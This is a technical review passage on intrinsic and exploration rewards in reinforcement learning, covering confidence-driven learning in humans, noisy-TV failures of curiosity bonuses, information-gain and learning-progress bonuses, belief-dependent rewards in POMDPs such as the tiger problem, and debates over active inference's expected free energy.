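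Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with the confidence prediction error. People with a stronger response tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.40 in the left ventral striatum and a weaker, non-significant one in the right. This fits the idea that confidence acts as a reward, but a correlation cannot show that the signal caused the learning. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* notes that mere exposure to a stimulus can also improve performance without feedback.

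Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, tested whether confidence can also change how much people think an option is worth. They analysed data from 64 people who learned the value of unfamiliar symbols by choosing between pairs of them. Each choice earned a scratch card that showed how much money the person had won. In the middle of most blocks, the cards for 5 to 15 choices stayed covered, but participants knew the hidden winnings would still count.

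During those choices, people became more confident but no more accurate. They also tended to repeat their earlier choices more often, though this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.064). The best-fitting of six models changed the estimated value $v$ of the chosen symbol by

$$v \leftarrow v + \gamma\,(c - \bar c)$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the effect. It beat models in which values stayed the same, fell without feedback, or rose after every choice regardless of confidence.

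The model also predicted a small rise in accuracy that did not occur, and people's own ratings of the symbols did not spread apart as expected. Ptasczynski and colleagues checked with simulated data that their method could tell the models apart, a check that was not done in the planning studies. But they found no pattern in behaviour that clearly distinguished the winning model, and they acknowledge that effects this weak could be false positives.

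### When a confident learner is wrong

Learning from confidence can strengthen a mistake. Suppose symbol A is worth 18 euros on average and symbol B 21, but early luck has led someone to value A at 20 and B at 17. The cards are now covered. The person chooses A with a confidence of 0.7, above their usual 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 8, close to the average fitted value, A's estimated value rises by 1.6 to 21.6. The person will probably be even more confident the next time they choose A, and nothing corrects the error until the cards are visible again.

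The reference level $\bar c$ affects how long this can go on. If people kept a separate average for each symbol, their average for A would soon catch up with their confidence in A, and the reward would fade. The best-fitting model has a single average for all symbols, so a favourite symbol can keep producing above-average confidence and gaining value.

*Learning to make better decisions*, an essay on how people learn to think, describes a similar danger in reasoning. Flawed reasoning often feels good when it leads to a flattering conclusion, and the good feeling may reinforce the flaw. Careful reasoning takes effort and sometimes leads to unwelcome conclusions, so people may learn to avoid it.

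People without feedback can also be most wrong when they feel most certain. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports an experiment in which participants saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by an AI, and had to decide which was which. Average confidence was about the same with and without feedback. But without feedback, the answers participants gave with the highest confidence were right less than half the time, worse than guessing. With feedback, confident answers were usually right. A learner who treated confidence as a reward without getting feedback would strengthen the cues that misled them.

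External feedback seems to work especially well on confident errors. Psychologists have found that people remember a correction better when they were sure of the wrong answer, which *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* calls the hypercorrection effect. An occasional external score may therefore be enough to keep a mostly self-taught learner on course, if it comes when the learner is confidently wrong.

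## Rewards for exploring an unknown environment

Participants in the web-of-cash experiments always knew how the spider moved. An agent in an unfamiliar place may not know what its actions do and can find out only by trying them. Trying actions at random works badly when external reward is rare. If a game gives a reward only after one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four possible moves each time, a program that moves at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

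An exploration bonus gives the program something to learn from before the first payoff. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at step $t$ as

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

where $r^{e}_t$ is the external reward, $r^{i}_t$ is the bonus, and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. Bonuses differ in what they measure, and the choice matters most when part of the environment is random.

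### A screen of noise and a switch

Suppose a robot is in a room with a screen and a switch. The robot knows that each of the screen's 64 pixels is black or white with equal probability each time it looks. The switch always lights the same one of two lamps, but the robot does not know which. With black as 0 and white as 1, the best prediction for any pixel is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. The robot's first prediction about the lamps has the same error.

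| Bonus | Screen, 1st look | Screen, 100th look | Switch, 1st press | Switch, 100th press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Count bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Learning progress (fall in squared error) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Here $N$ is the number of times the robot has made the same observation, including this time. The screen can show $2^{64}$ images, so it practically never repeats one.

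A robot rewarded for prediction errors, or for seeing images it has rarely seen before, will end up watching a screen of random pixels forever, although it has nothing to learn there. This is usually called the noisy-TV problem. If the robot did not already know that the pixels were random, it would gain some information and make some learning progress at first, but both would fade as its predicted probabilities settled at 0.5.

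### Prediction error

A prediction-error bonus needs only a model that predicts the next observation, and it equals the size of the model's error. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested this with neural networks on 14 Atari games. Programs with the bonus learned significantly faster than one that acted at random some of the time. In one game, the model was bad at predicting the effects of surfacing, so surfacing earned a large bonus and the program learned to do it at the right moment. After a dramatic change of scene, however, nearly every state earned about the same bonus, so the bonus no longer guided the program.

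The best-known version from 2017, the intrinsic curiosity module, predicts a summary of the next observation instead of the raw pixels:

$$r^{i}_t = \lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \hat\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) \rVert^2$$

The summary $\phi$ comes from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two observations. $\phi$ therefore tends to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest, such as a television that flickers by itself. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Because the noise depended on the agent's actions, it slowed learning drastically, although some agents still found the external reward after long training. According to the study, a weak model or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem without any true randomness, because the agent's prediction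 errors never go away.

Random network distillation (2018) passes each observation through a network $f$ with fixed random weights, trains a second network $\hat f$ to copy the output, and uses the copying error $\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$ as the bonus, so it does not need to predict the future. The error is small for observations like those $\hat f$ was trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The target has no randomness, since $f$ always gives the same output for the same input, but a screen that keeps showing new images still produces unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that, in a maze where the agent could watch a noisy television at any time, watching it still earned the highest bonuses.

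Another fix, from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), is to train the model to estimate how noisy each outcome is and subtract that estimate from the prediction error. For the screen, this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but only after the model has seen enough noise to estimate it well.

### Visit counts and novelty

Counting works well in a small environment, where every state comes round again. In a large one nearly every observation is new, so the agent needs a measure of how familiar an observation is. Marc Bellemare and colleagues derived one in 2016 from a model that assigns probabilities to observations. If the model gives an observation probability $\rho$ before seeing it and $\rho'$ after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

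$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

The bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, where $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count. Suppose the model gives one of four possible observations a probability of 1/4 before it occurs and 2/5 afterward. The pseudo-count is then (1/4 × 3/5)/(2/5 − 1/4) = 1. Seeing a familiar observation again barely changes its probability, so its pseudo-count is large and its bonus is small.

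*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that such a bonus can lead an agent to choose varied observations over informative ones. In its example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. In play, the display keeps responding with random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. An agent that maximises a count bonus over 64 or more steps always chooses play, as does one that maximises a reward for surprising observations, however patient it is. These agents maximise their rewards perfectly, so better learning would not help.

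Some newer bonuses count only within the current episode, or attempt, and start again at the next. This suits environments that change from one attempt to the next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies one called E3B:

$$b_t = \phi_t^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{k<t}\phi_k\phi_k^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_t$$

Here $\phi_t$ lists the features of the observation at step $t$, the sum covers the earlier steps of the episode, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If each observation had its own feature, the bonus would equal $1/(N+\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of times the observation occurred earlier in the episode. When observations share features, the bonus is also smaller for an observation that resembles earlier ones. The bonus does not have the potential-based form that the shaping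 theorem requires, so it may change which policy is best.

### Information gain

A bonus for information gain requires the agent to have beliefs about how its environment works. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown workings and $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen. The bonus measures how far one step changes the agent's beliefs:

$$r^{i}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta\mid h_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\big\|\,p(\theta\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

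The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities. For the switch, the probability of the correct lamp rises from 0.5 to 1, so the divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The screen doesn't change the robot's beliefs, so the divergence is 0 bits.

A neural network can have millions of weights, which makes exact beliefs about them infeasible to compute. *VIME* (variational information maximizing exploration, 2016) keeps a simple approximate distribution over the weights and measures how much each experience shifts it. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a comparison on simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. A standard learner without a bonus failed completely.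 VIME and a count-based bonus both succeeded. VIME did better on one task, and the count-based bonus did better on another.

Later programs usually train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, use an upper bound on the information gain:

$$I_u(s,a) = \sum_{j}\log\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

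Here $\sigma_j$ is the networks' disagreement about the $j$-th predicted quantity and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If the disagreement is twice the noise, the term is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats, and if it is a tenth of the noise, the term is about 0.01. Networks trained on the noisy screen all learn to predict 0.5 for every pixel, so they agree and the bonus disappears. The drawback is the computation needed to train several models.

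### Learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills improve. A bonus based on it rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error, rather than for the error itself. Schmidhuber proposed this bonus in 1991, and it was the earliest remedy for the random-noise problem. People also seem to follow their own learning progress when they explore.

Hou and colleagues built a modern version, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. A second network learns, from a queue of recent errors, how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

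$$r^{i}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon^{(\tau-1)}_t\big] - \varepsilon^{(\tau)}_t$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the mean squared error and $\tau$ counts updates. If the error on some event falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the bonus is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. On the screen both terms are $\ln 0.25$ on average, so the bonus averages zero.

Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This does not establish that the bonus rises and falls with information gain, as they say it does, because a large bonus could still accompany a small gain.

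They also tested how much of its environment an agent explores when no reward guides it. In a simulated hill-climbing task, they divided the possible positions and speeds of a car into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In a noisy version of the task, one extra action froze the car and returned random observations.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
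| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt prediction error the most, as the robot example suggests, and learning progress the least. Without noise, however, learning progress explored less than disagreement. Its lead in the noisy version is uncertain because it rests on five runs whose results varied by about 15 points. Results were similar in a three-dimensional maze, where LPM explored the most with a noisy wall or a noise-producing action, but a bonus based on distance from past observations explored slightly more without noise.

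### Why a limited agent may need a different goal

Each of these bonuses rewards the agent for something its designer does not ultimately want. The optimal-reward argument explains why this can still pay. It separates the reward by which a designer judges an agent from the reward that the agent tries to maximise. For an agent of a given design $G$, the best internal reward is

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F_{\text{ext}}(h) \mid h \sim G(R)\big]$$

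where $h$ is the history that the agent produces when it pursues $R$, and $F_{\text{ext}}(h)$ is the external return of that history. The external reward is one of the candidates, so the best candidate cannot do worse. As the worm-hunting birds showed, only a limited agent can do better. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) put the argument in evolutionary terms, with evolution as the designer and reproductive success as the standard.

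The best internal reward depends on the agent's limits, as Sorg and colleagues showed with another of their simulated birds. Worms appeared in one of two corners, and the direct route between them crossed a dark room where the bird could not tell two positions apart. Its model of the room was therefore always wrong. With external reward alone, the bird kept entering the room expecting to cross it, but came out on the side where it had entered. The candidate rewards combined terms for eating, persistent errors in the bird's model, and trying actions it had rarely taken.

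| Bird | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0044 |
| External reward only | 0.0138 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0895 |
| Best route around the dark room | 0.0903 |

The best internal reward had a small positive weight for rarely tried actions and a large negative weight for model error. This bird did best by avoiding what it could not predict, because its model could never represent the room correctly. A prediction-error bonus would encourage the opposite. In a second world, where a fan blew the bird off course, it got 0.0782 worms per step with the same internal reward, compared with 0.0335 with external reward alone.

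### Learning the reward itself

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, adjusts the reward during the agent's life instead of searching through many candidates in advance. Zheng and colleagues train a network to produce the internal reward, and the agent updates its policy from that reward alone. The training program then calculates how a small change to the network would have changed the updated policy and, through it, the external reward over the rest of the agent's life. It adjusts the network to increase that external reward. The network takes the agent's whole history as input, so it can reward something once and then stop.

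In one test, three objects had random values that stayed fixed within each lifetime. Object A could be worth anything from −1 to 1, B was never worth more than 0, and C was worth up to 0.5. The trained network rewarded agents for trying A and C in turn, then for returning to the better one, and it discouraged them from choosing B throughout. In another test, A and C swapped values every 250 attempts, and the network began to discourage the agent from choosing its current favourite shortly before each swap.

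These rewards also helped agents with different moves and a different learning algorithm, because they specify what to achieve rather than how to act. When the moves stayed the same, though, a method that transferred a trained policy learned faster. All of these tests used small grid worlds.

A learned or searched reward can fail in situations not included in its training. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a search for a reward with 12 adjustable numbers that rewarded agents for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing a door. The search took 1,560 training runs on two tasks. On a third task not used in the search, the agents' success rate averaged 46% over training, compared with 6% for a novelty bonus and 0.4% for external reward alone. A hand-designed reward specifically for the right key and door events reached 77%.

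Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that satisfied all their internal needs at once. On one of the two original tasks, the average success rate fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% achieved by agents with external reward alone. The agents collected almost all the internal reward available while mostly failing the task. The search for rewards had not included such a shortcut, so it could not select rewards that resisted it.

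### Information-gain bonuses since 2024

MaxInfoRL adds information gain to a common rule for choosing actions at random in proportion to their promise:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha + I(s,a)\big)$$

If two actions have the same estimated return but one offers 0.69 nats more information, the program chooses the more informative action twice as often. For the program to choose both equally often, the less informative action needs an estimated return 0.69 higher when $\alpha = 1$, but only 0.069 higher when $\alpha = 0.1$, so reward counts for more as $\alpha$ falls.

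The practical version has a separate weight for information and sets it automatically. It keeps a slowly changing copy of the policy. The weight rises when the expected information gain is lower under the current policy than under the copy, and falls when it is higher.

Over five runs per task, MaxInfoRL matched or beat competing methods on standard simulated control tasks. Those methods included the same learner without the bonus, two that explored first and pursued reward afterwards, and two that added a bonus but weighted it differently. MaxInfoRL's advantage was clearest when the researchers penalised large movements, which encourages an agent to stay still. It also reached the highest returns reported until then for a program that learned to control a simulated humanoid from images without planning in a model. The researchers proved a performance guarantee only for bandits, problems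 in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and its choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total return an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, proved such a bound for problems with lasting consequences. Their program plans in its average model of the environment and maximises

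$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} r(x_t,u_t) + \lambda_n \lVert \sigma_n(x_t,u_t)\rVert\Big]$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, and $\sigma_n$ the model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes. With a large enough $\lambda_n$, this sum is at least as high as the true return of any policy, so the program never overlooks a good policy out of ignorance. If it tries a policy that only looked good, the resulting data lower the uncertainty, and the mistake corrects itself.

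The regret after $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ episodes can provide about the environment. For many kinds of smooth dynamics, $\Gamma_N$ grows only slightly faster than a logarithm. The proof assumes that the statistical model is well calibrated and that its model class contains the true dynamics. The larger experiments used neural networks instead and tuned $\lambda_n$ as MaxInfoRL does.

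The exploration bonus made no difference to a strong existing learner on most tasks with images as input, but it helped where reward was rare. In the Atari game Venture, the learner scored nothing without it. A real radio-controlled car learned a drifting parking manoeuvre in 20 trials with the bonus. Without it, the same method succeeded in one attempt out of five, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was.

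### How fast a bonus should fade

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, found that a bonus for raw information gain fades before the agent's estimates are reliable. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent scores each action by its expected reward plus the information it should bring. After $N$ visits to a situation, the information from another visit falls roughly as $1/N$, while the likely error in the agent's estimate falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

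Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.55 and another pays 1 with probability 0.6. An agent tries the second machine and gets one win followed by three losses, an average of 0.25. With a bonus of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tries, the machine scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the agent never tries it again or learns that it is better. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, it scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent tries it again.

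Kandemir and Çelikok proved that an agent with a fixed weight on raw information gain can make this kind of mistake with a probability that never shrinks, so its regret grows linearly with the number of episodes. Using the square root of the information gain instead makes regret grow as the square root of the number of steps, but this guarantee is no better than one based on visit counts.

The bonuses in the two recent programs shrink at different rates. SOMBRL's bonus is proportional to $\sigma$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, while MaxInfoRL's is close to $\sigma^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ once uncertainty is small, so it shrinks as $1/N$. The negative result does not apply directly to MaxInfoRL, because the program keeps choosing actions partly at random and adjusts the bonus's weight during learning.

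Information gain does have an advantage when the goal can change. Kandemir and Çelikok considered an opponent who sets a new goal for each episode after seeing the agent's data. A bonus fitted to one goal at a time can leave the agent wrongly confident about the next, and the agent's regret grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Information about the environment is useful for any goal, and the guarantee for the square-root bonus still holds.

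### When a bonus gets in the way

An exploration bonus that does not fade changes the problem the agent is solving. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such a bonus can keep an agent returning to places it already understands and bias its final policy. In Zheng and colleagues' hidden-goal task, count and prediction-error bonuses helped until the agent found the goal, then distracted it from going back. Designers can lower the bonus's weight over time, and bonuses for information fade on their own in an unchanging environment. But a bonus should not fade where there is always something new to find. In Sorg and colleagues' simulations, a new worm appeared somewhere else after each meal, and the best birds never stopped exploring.

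Weighting information against external reward is also difficult, because the two have no common unit. In the MaxInfoRL experiments, one rival method that tuned its own weight quickly reduced it to zero and then stopped exploring. A fixed weight also did poorly on the tasks with movement penalties.

The broadest challenge to these bonuses came from Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They used the same strong learning program throughout and changed only the bonus. Recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its rare rewards, or on a standard set of seven hard-exploration games. On games where exploration was easy, bonuses sometimes did worse than occasional random moves. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for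 Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that several standard bonuses can slow learning when external reward is frequent. Only one of the bonus methods tested in *Beyond Surprise* did better than no bonus in the maze with a portable television, with an average return of 0.90 against 0.85.

Among the newer methods, MaxInfoRL and SOMBRL were also compared with the same learners without a bonus, so their gains do not come from a better underlying learner. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. The methods' inventors made these comparisons themselves, mostly with five runs per task. The clear gains are again on tasks where reward is rare or where the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing.

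## Planning with rewards that depend on beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a problem in which the agent cannot observe the whole state. A doctor, for example, may know how a disease affects a blood test but not whether this patient has the disease. Besides states, actions and rewards, a POMDP has observations that depend on the state without fully revealing it. Some actions, such as ordering a test, change only what the agent knows.

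### Listening at a door

In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates $b(s)$, the probability that the agent's belief state gives to state $s$:

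$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 50% to 85%. Another growl from the left raises it to 97%, while one from the right returns it to 50%. The planner calculates the value of each belief state from

$$V(b) = \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{o}P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b'_o)\Big]$$

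where $R$ contains only external reward. The table shows what this gives, without discounting, for an agent that listens until it has heard more growls from one side than the other by a certain number.

| Lead required before opening a door | Chance of avoiding the tiger | Average number of listens | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
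| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | **5.2** |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best policy is to wait for a lead of three. The planner listens about four times, even though it gets no reward for information, because listening improves its later choice of door. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, ran such a planner, looking six steps ahead, for 5,000 rounds. It avoided the tiger 99.5% of the time and earned an average reward of 5.15 per round.

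A planner has to look far enough ahead to get this result, because listens, like planning operations, are sometimes useful only in combination. After one growl, one more listen either confirms the agent's choice of door or makes the two doors equally good, so it is worth nothing by itself. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore stops listening and opens a door. In the same experiments, it avoided the tiger only 84.6% of the time and lost an average of 7.98.

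Exact planning for POMDPs is PSPACE-complete in general, so computer scientists believe it is even harder than the NP-hard problem of choosing the best first test. Practical planners take shortcuts, and some of these remove the reason to gather information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) discusses two. One assumes that the state will become visible after the next step, so finding it out now brings no advantage. The other, called open-loop planning, fixes a sequence of actions as if no more observations will arrive, so listening only lowers the total reward. Adding a reward for information can make such planners seek it.

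### Paying for certainty

In 2010 Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP, which adds a belief-dependent reward $\rho(b)$ to the usual one:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t) + \rho(b_t)\big)\Big]$$

A common choice for $\rho$ is negative entropy. In the tiger problem, this is −0.69 nats when the agent has no idea where the tiger is, −0.42 when the agent is 85% sure and 0 when the agent is certain.

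The new term complicates the computation. Expected external reward is linear in the probabilities that make up the belief state, which makes the value function $V$ convex. This means that, on average, gaining information never lowers the value of the agent's belief. Many POMDP solvers rely on this convexity. Negative entropy is also convex, so $V$ remains convex and researchers can adapt those solvers.

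The planner also needs more information at each point in its search, because entropy depends on the whole belief state. Ordinary reward depends on one state, so a planner can estimate it by simulating possible states one at a time. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) presents a planner that refines its beliefs as it searches and updates the belief-dependent rewards instead of recomputing them from scratch.

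Another choice is to reward information gain. Its effect is easy to work out when the hidden state stays fixed and the agent finishes by committing to an answer. The falls in entropy add up, so with a weight of $w$ and no discounting the agent's expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{external return}] + w\,H(b_0) - w\,\mathbb{E}[H(b_{\text{commit}})]$$

Because the starting entropy $H(b_0)$ does not depend on what the agent does, the information reward is equivalent to a penalty of $w$ for each nat of entropy that remains when the agent commits to a decision. This penalty applies even if removing the uncertainty could not change the decision, whereas the pseudo-reward in planning is zero when new information leaves the plan unchanged.

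In the tiger problem, an average of 0.034 nats of uncertainty remains at a lead of three and 0.008 at a lead of four. Waiting for a lead of four reduces the average external return by 0.97, so the penalty changes the agent's behaviour only if $w$ is above about 37. Cooper and Velasquez's results fit this calculation. Their planner averaged 5.02 with a weight of 1 and 5.42 with a weight of 20, but only 4.15 and 4.13 with weights of 50 and 100, close to the table's 4.2 for a lead of four.

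### Paying for correct guesses

Matthijs Spaan and colleagues found a way to reward certainty without changing the mathematics of an ordinary POMDP. In their version, POMDP-IR (for "information rewards"), the agent can guess about the hidden state alongside each ordinary action, or decline to guess. A correct guess earns a reward and a wrong one brings a penalty, but the guess has no other effect.

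The sizes of the reward and penalty determine how sure the agent must be before it guesses. Suppose a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9. If the agent's best guess has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward for guessing is $p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$, so it guesses only when it is more than 90% sure. After one growl it would decline to guess. After two from the same side it would expect 0.70 from guessing, which gives it a reason to listen a second time even if it never has to open a door.

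Because the reward for a guess depends on the state and the action, a standard solver can handle it, though the solver must search a larger set of actions. The expected reward of the best available guess, $\max(0, 10p - 9)$, is a convex function of the belief state, so the guesses act as a piecewise-linear belief-dependent reward. A designer may also find it easier to require 90% confidence than to choose a weight for entropy.

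### When knowledge is the task

If a surveillance system's only job is to report where an intruder is, a reward for certainty is part of the task. It is therefore an external reward, and better planning would not make it redundant. *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (2025) uses belief-dependent rewards for a controller that needs to learn the properties of the system it controls, and notes that ordinary POMDPs have no explicit way to represent reducing uncertainty as a goal. POMDP-IR gets around this by turning the goal into a series of guesses.

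*Active Inference with People* (2026) describes adaptive experiments in which a program chooses each design based partly on how much information it is likely to provide and partly on how useful the participant's response is likely to be.

Whether diagnosis calls for a separate reward for accuracy depends on how the result is used. A laboratory whose product is a report could reasonably reward accuracy for its own sake. When a doctor is choosing a treatment, a test is already valuable because it can prevent the harm of treating the wrong disease, and a separate reward for accuracy could lead to tests that make no difference to the patient.

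Rewarding an agent only for gathering information does not make it use what it learns. When Cooper and Velasquez removed the payoffs for the final decision, their agent still gathered information but opened the correct door only 50.1% of the time.

### The information term in expected free energy

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston did most to develop, has its own formula for valuing information. It describes perception as the reduction of a quantity called variational free energy:

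$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the agent's belief about the state, and $p(o,s)$ is the joint probability of the observation and state under its model. $F$ is at least $-\ln p(o)$, the agent's surprise at the observation, and equals it when $q(s)$ is the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

For action, the theory replaces rewards with a distribution $\tilde p(o)$ that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The logarithm $\ln \tilde p(o)$ then works as a reward. Since the agent has not yet made its future observations, it averages over those it predicts. The expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ is

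$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi) - \ln\tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

The next step writes the preferred combination of states and observations as $\tilde p(o,s) = \tilde p(o)\,q(s\mid o,\pi)$, the preference for an observation times the belief the agent would hold after seeing it. Substituting this gives

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi) - \ln q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln\tilde p(o)\big]$$

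The two beliefs about $s$ combine into a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]$$

Minimising $G$ therefore means maximising expected reward plus expected information gain. Writers on active inference call these the pragmatic and epistemic values. The first listen at the tiger's door has an epistemic value of 0.27 nats. Cooper and Velasquez proved that minimising $G$ gives the same policy as solving a ρ-POMDP that rewards information gain with a weight of 1, provided that the agent evaluates later choices in the same way and observing leaves the hidden state unchanged.

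### Does the term follow from the principle?

Supporters of active inference consider its epistemic term a major advantage, because other methods add exploration bonuses by hand. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), active inference makes information gain an intrinsic objective and does not treat it as separate from reward. The usual argument is that living things act to minimise free energy, so they must expect to keep doing so, and because the future is uncertain, they have to minimise its expected value.

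Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argued that the last step fails, because $G$ is not the expected value of the free energy. Perception uses the belief held after an observation, whereas $G$ uses the belief held before it. Carrying the perceptual formula into the future gives

$$G_{\text{future}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln\tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

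The difference $G_{\text{future}} - G$ is the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues concluded that the epistemic term is present in $G$ "by construction". $G_{\text{future}}$ contains no drive to explore, whether $\tilde p(o,s)$ is split their way or as in the derivation above. Their split, into a preference for observations given states and a belief about states, makes $G_{\text{future}}$ penalise information gain. With the split used above, the beliefs cancel and only expected reward remains.

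One proposed replacement for expected free energy measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants. It has the same epistemic term and becomes the ordinary free energy once the observation arrives. The agent can therefore perceive and plan with one formula, although using this formula is still a choice about what an agent should minimise.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) examined four versions of the expected free energy formula that other authors treat as interchangeable. They found that all four follow from a definition that nobody has rigorously justified. A different definition has a justification, but only two versions follow from it, and the version with information gain is not one of them.

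They also found that an agent's preferences about observations may conflict with its preferences about states. Suppose an instrument with two readings shows the true state 60% of the time. An agent that wants to see a certain reading 80% of the time can't satisfy that preference, since even the right state would produce the reading only 60% of the time. Friston and colleagues have shown that the versions agree for systems with almost no random fluctuations. But observations in such systems reveal the state almost perfectly, so this result leaves out the uncertainty that makes a POMDP difficult.

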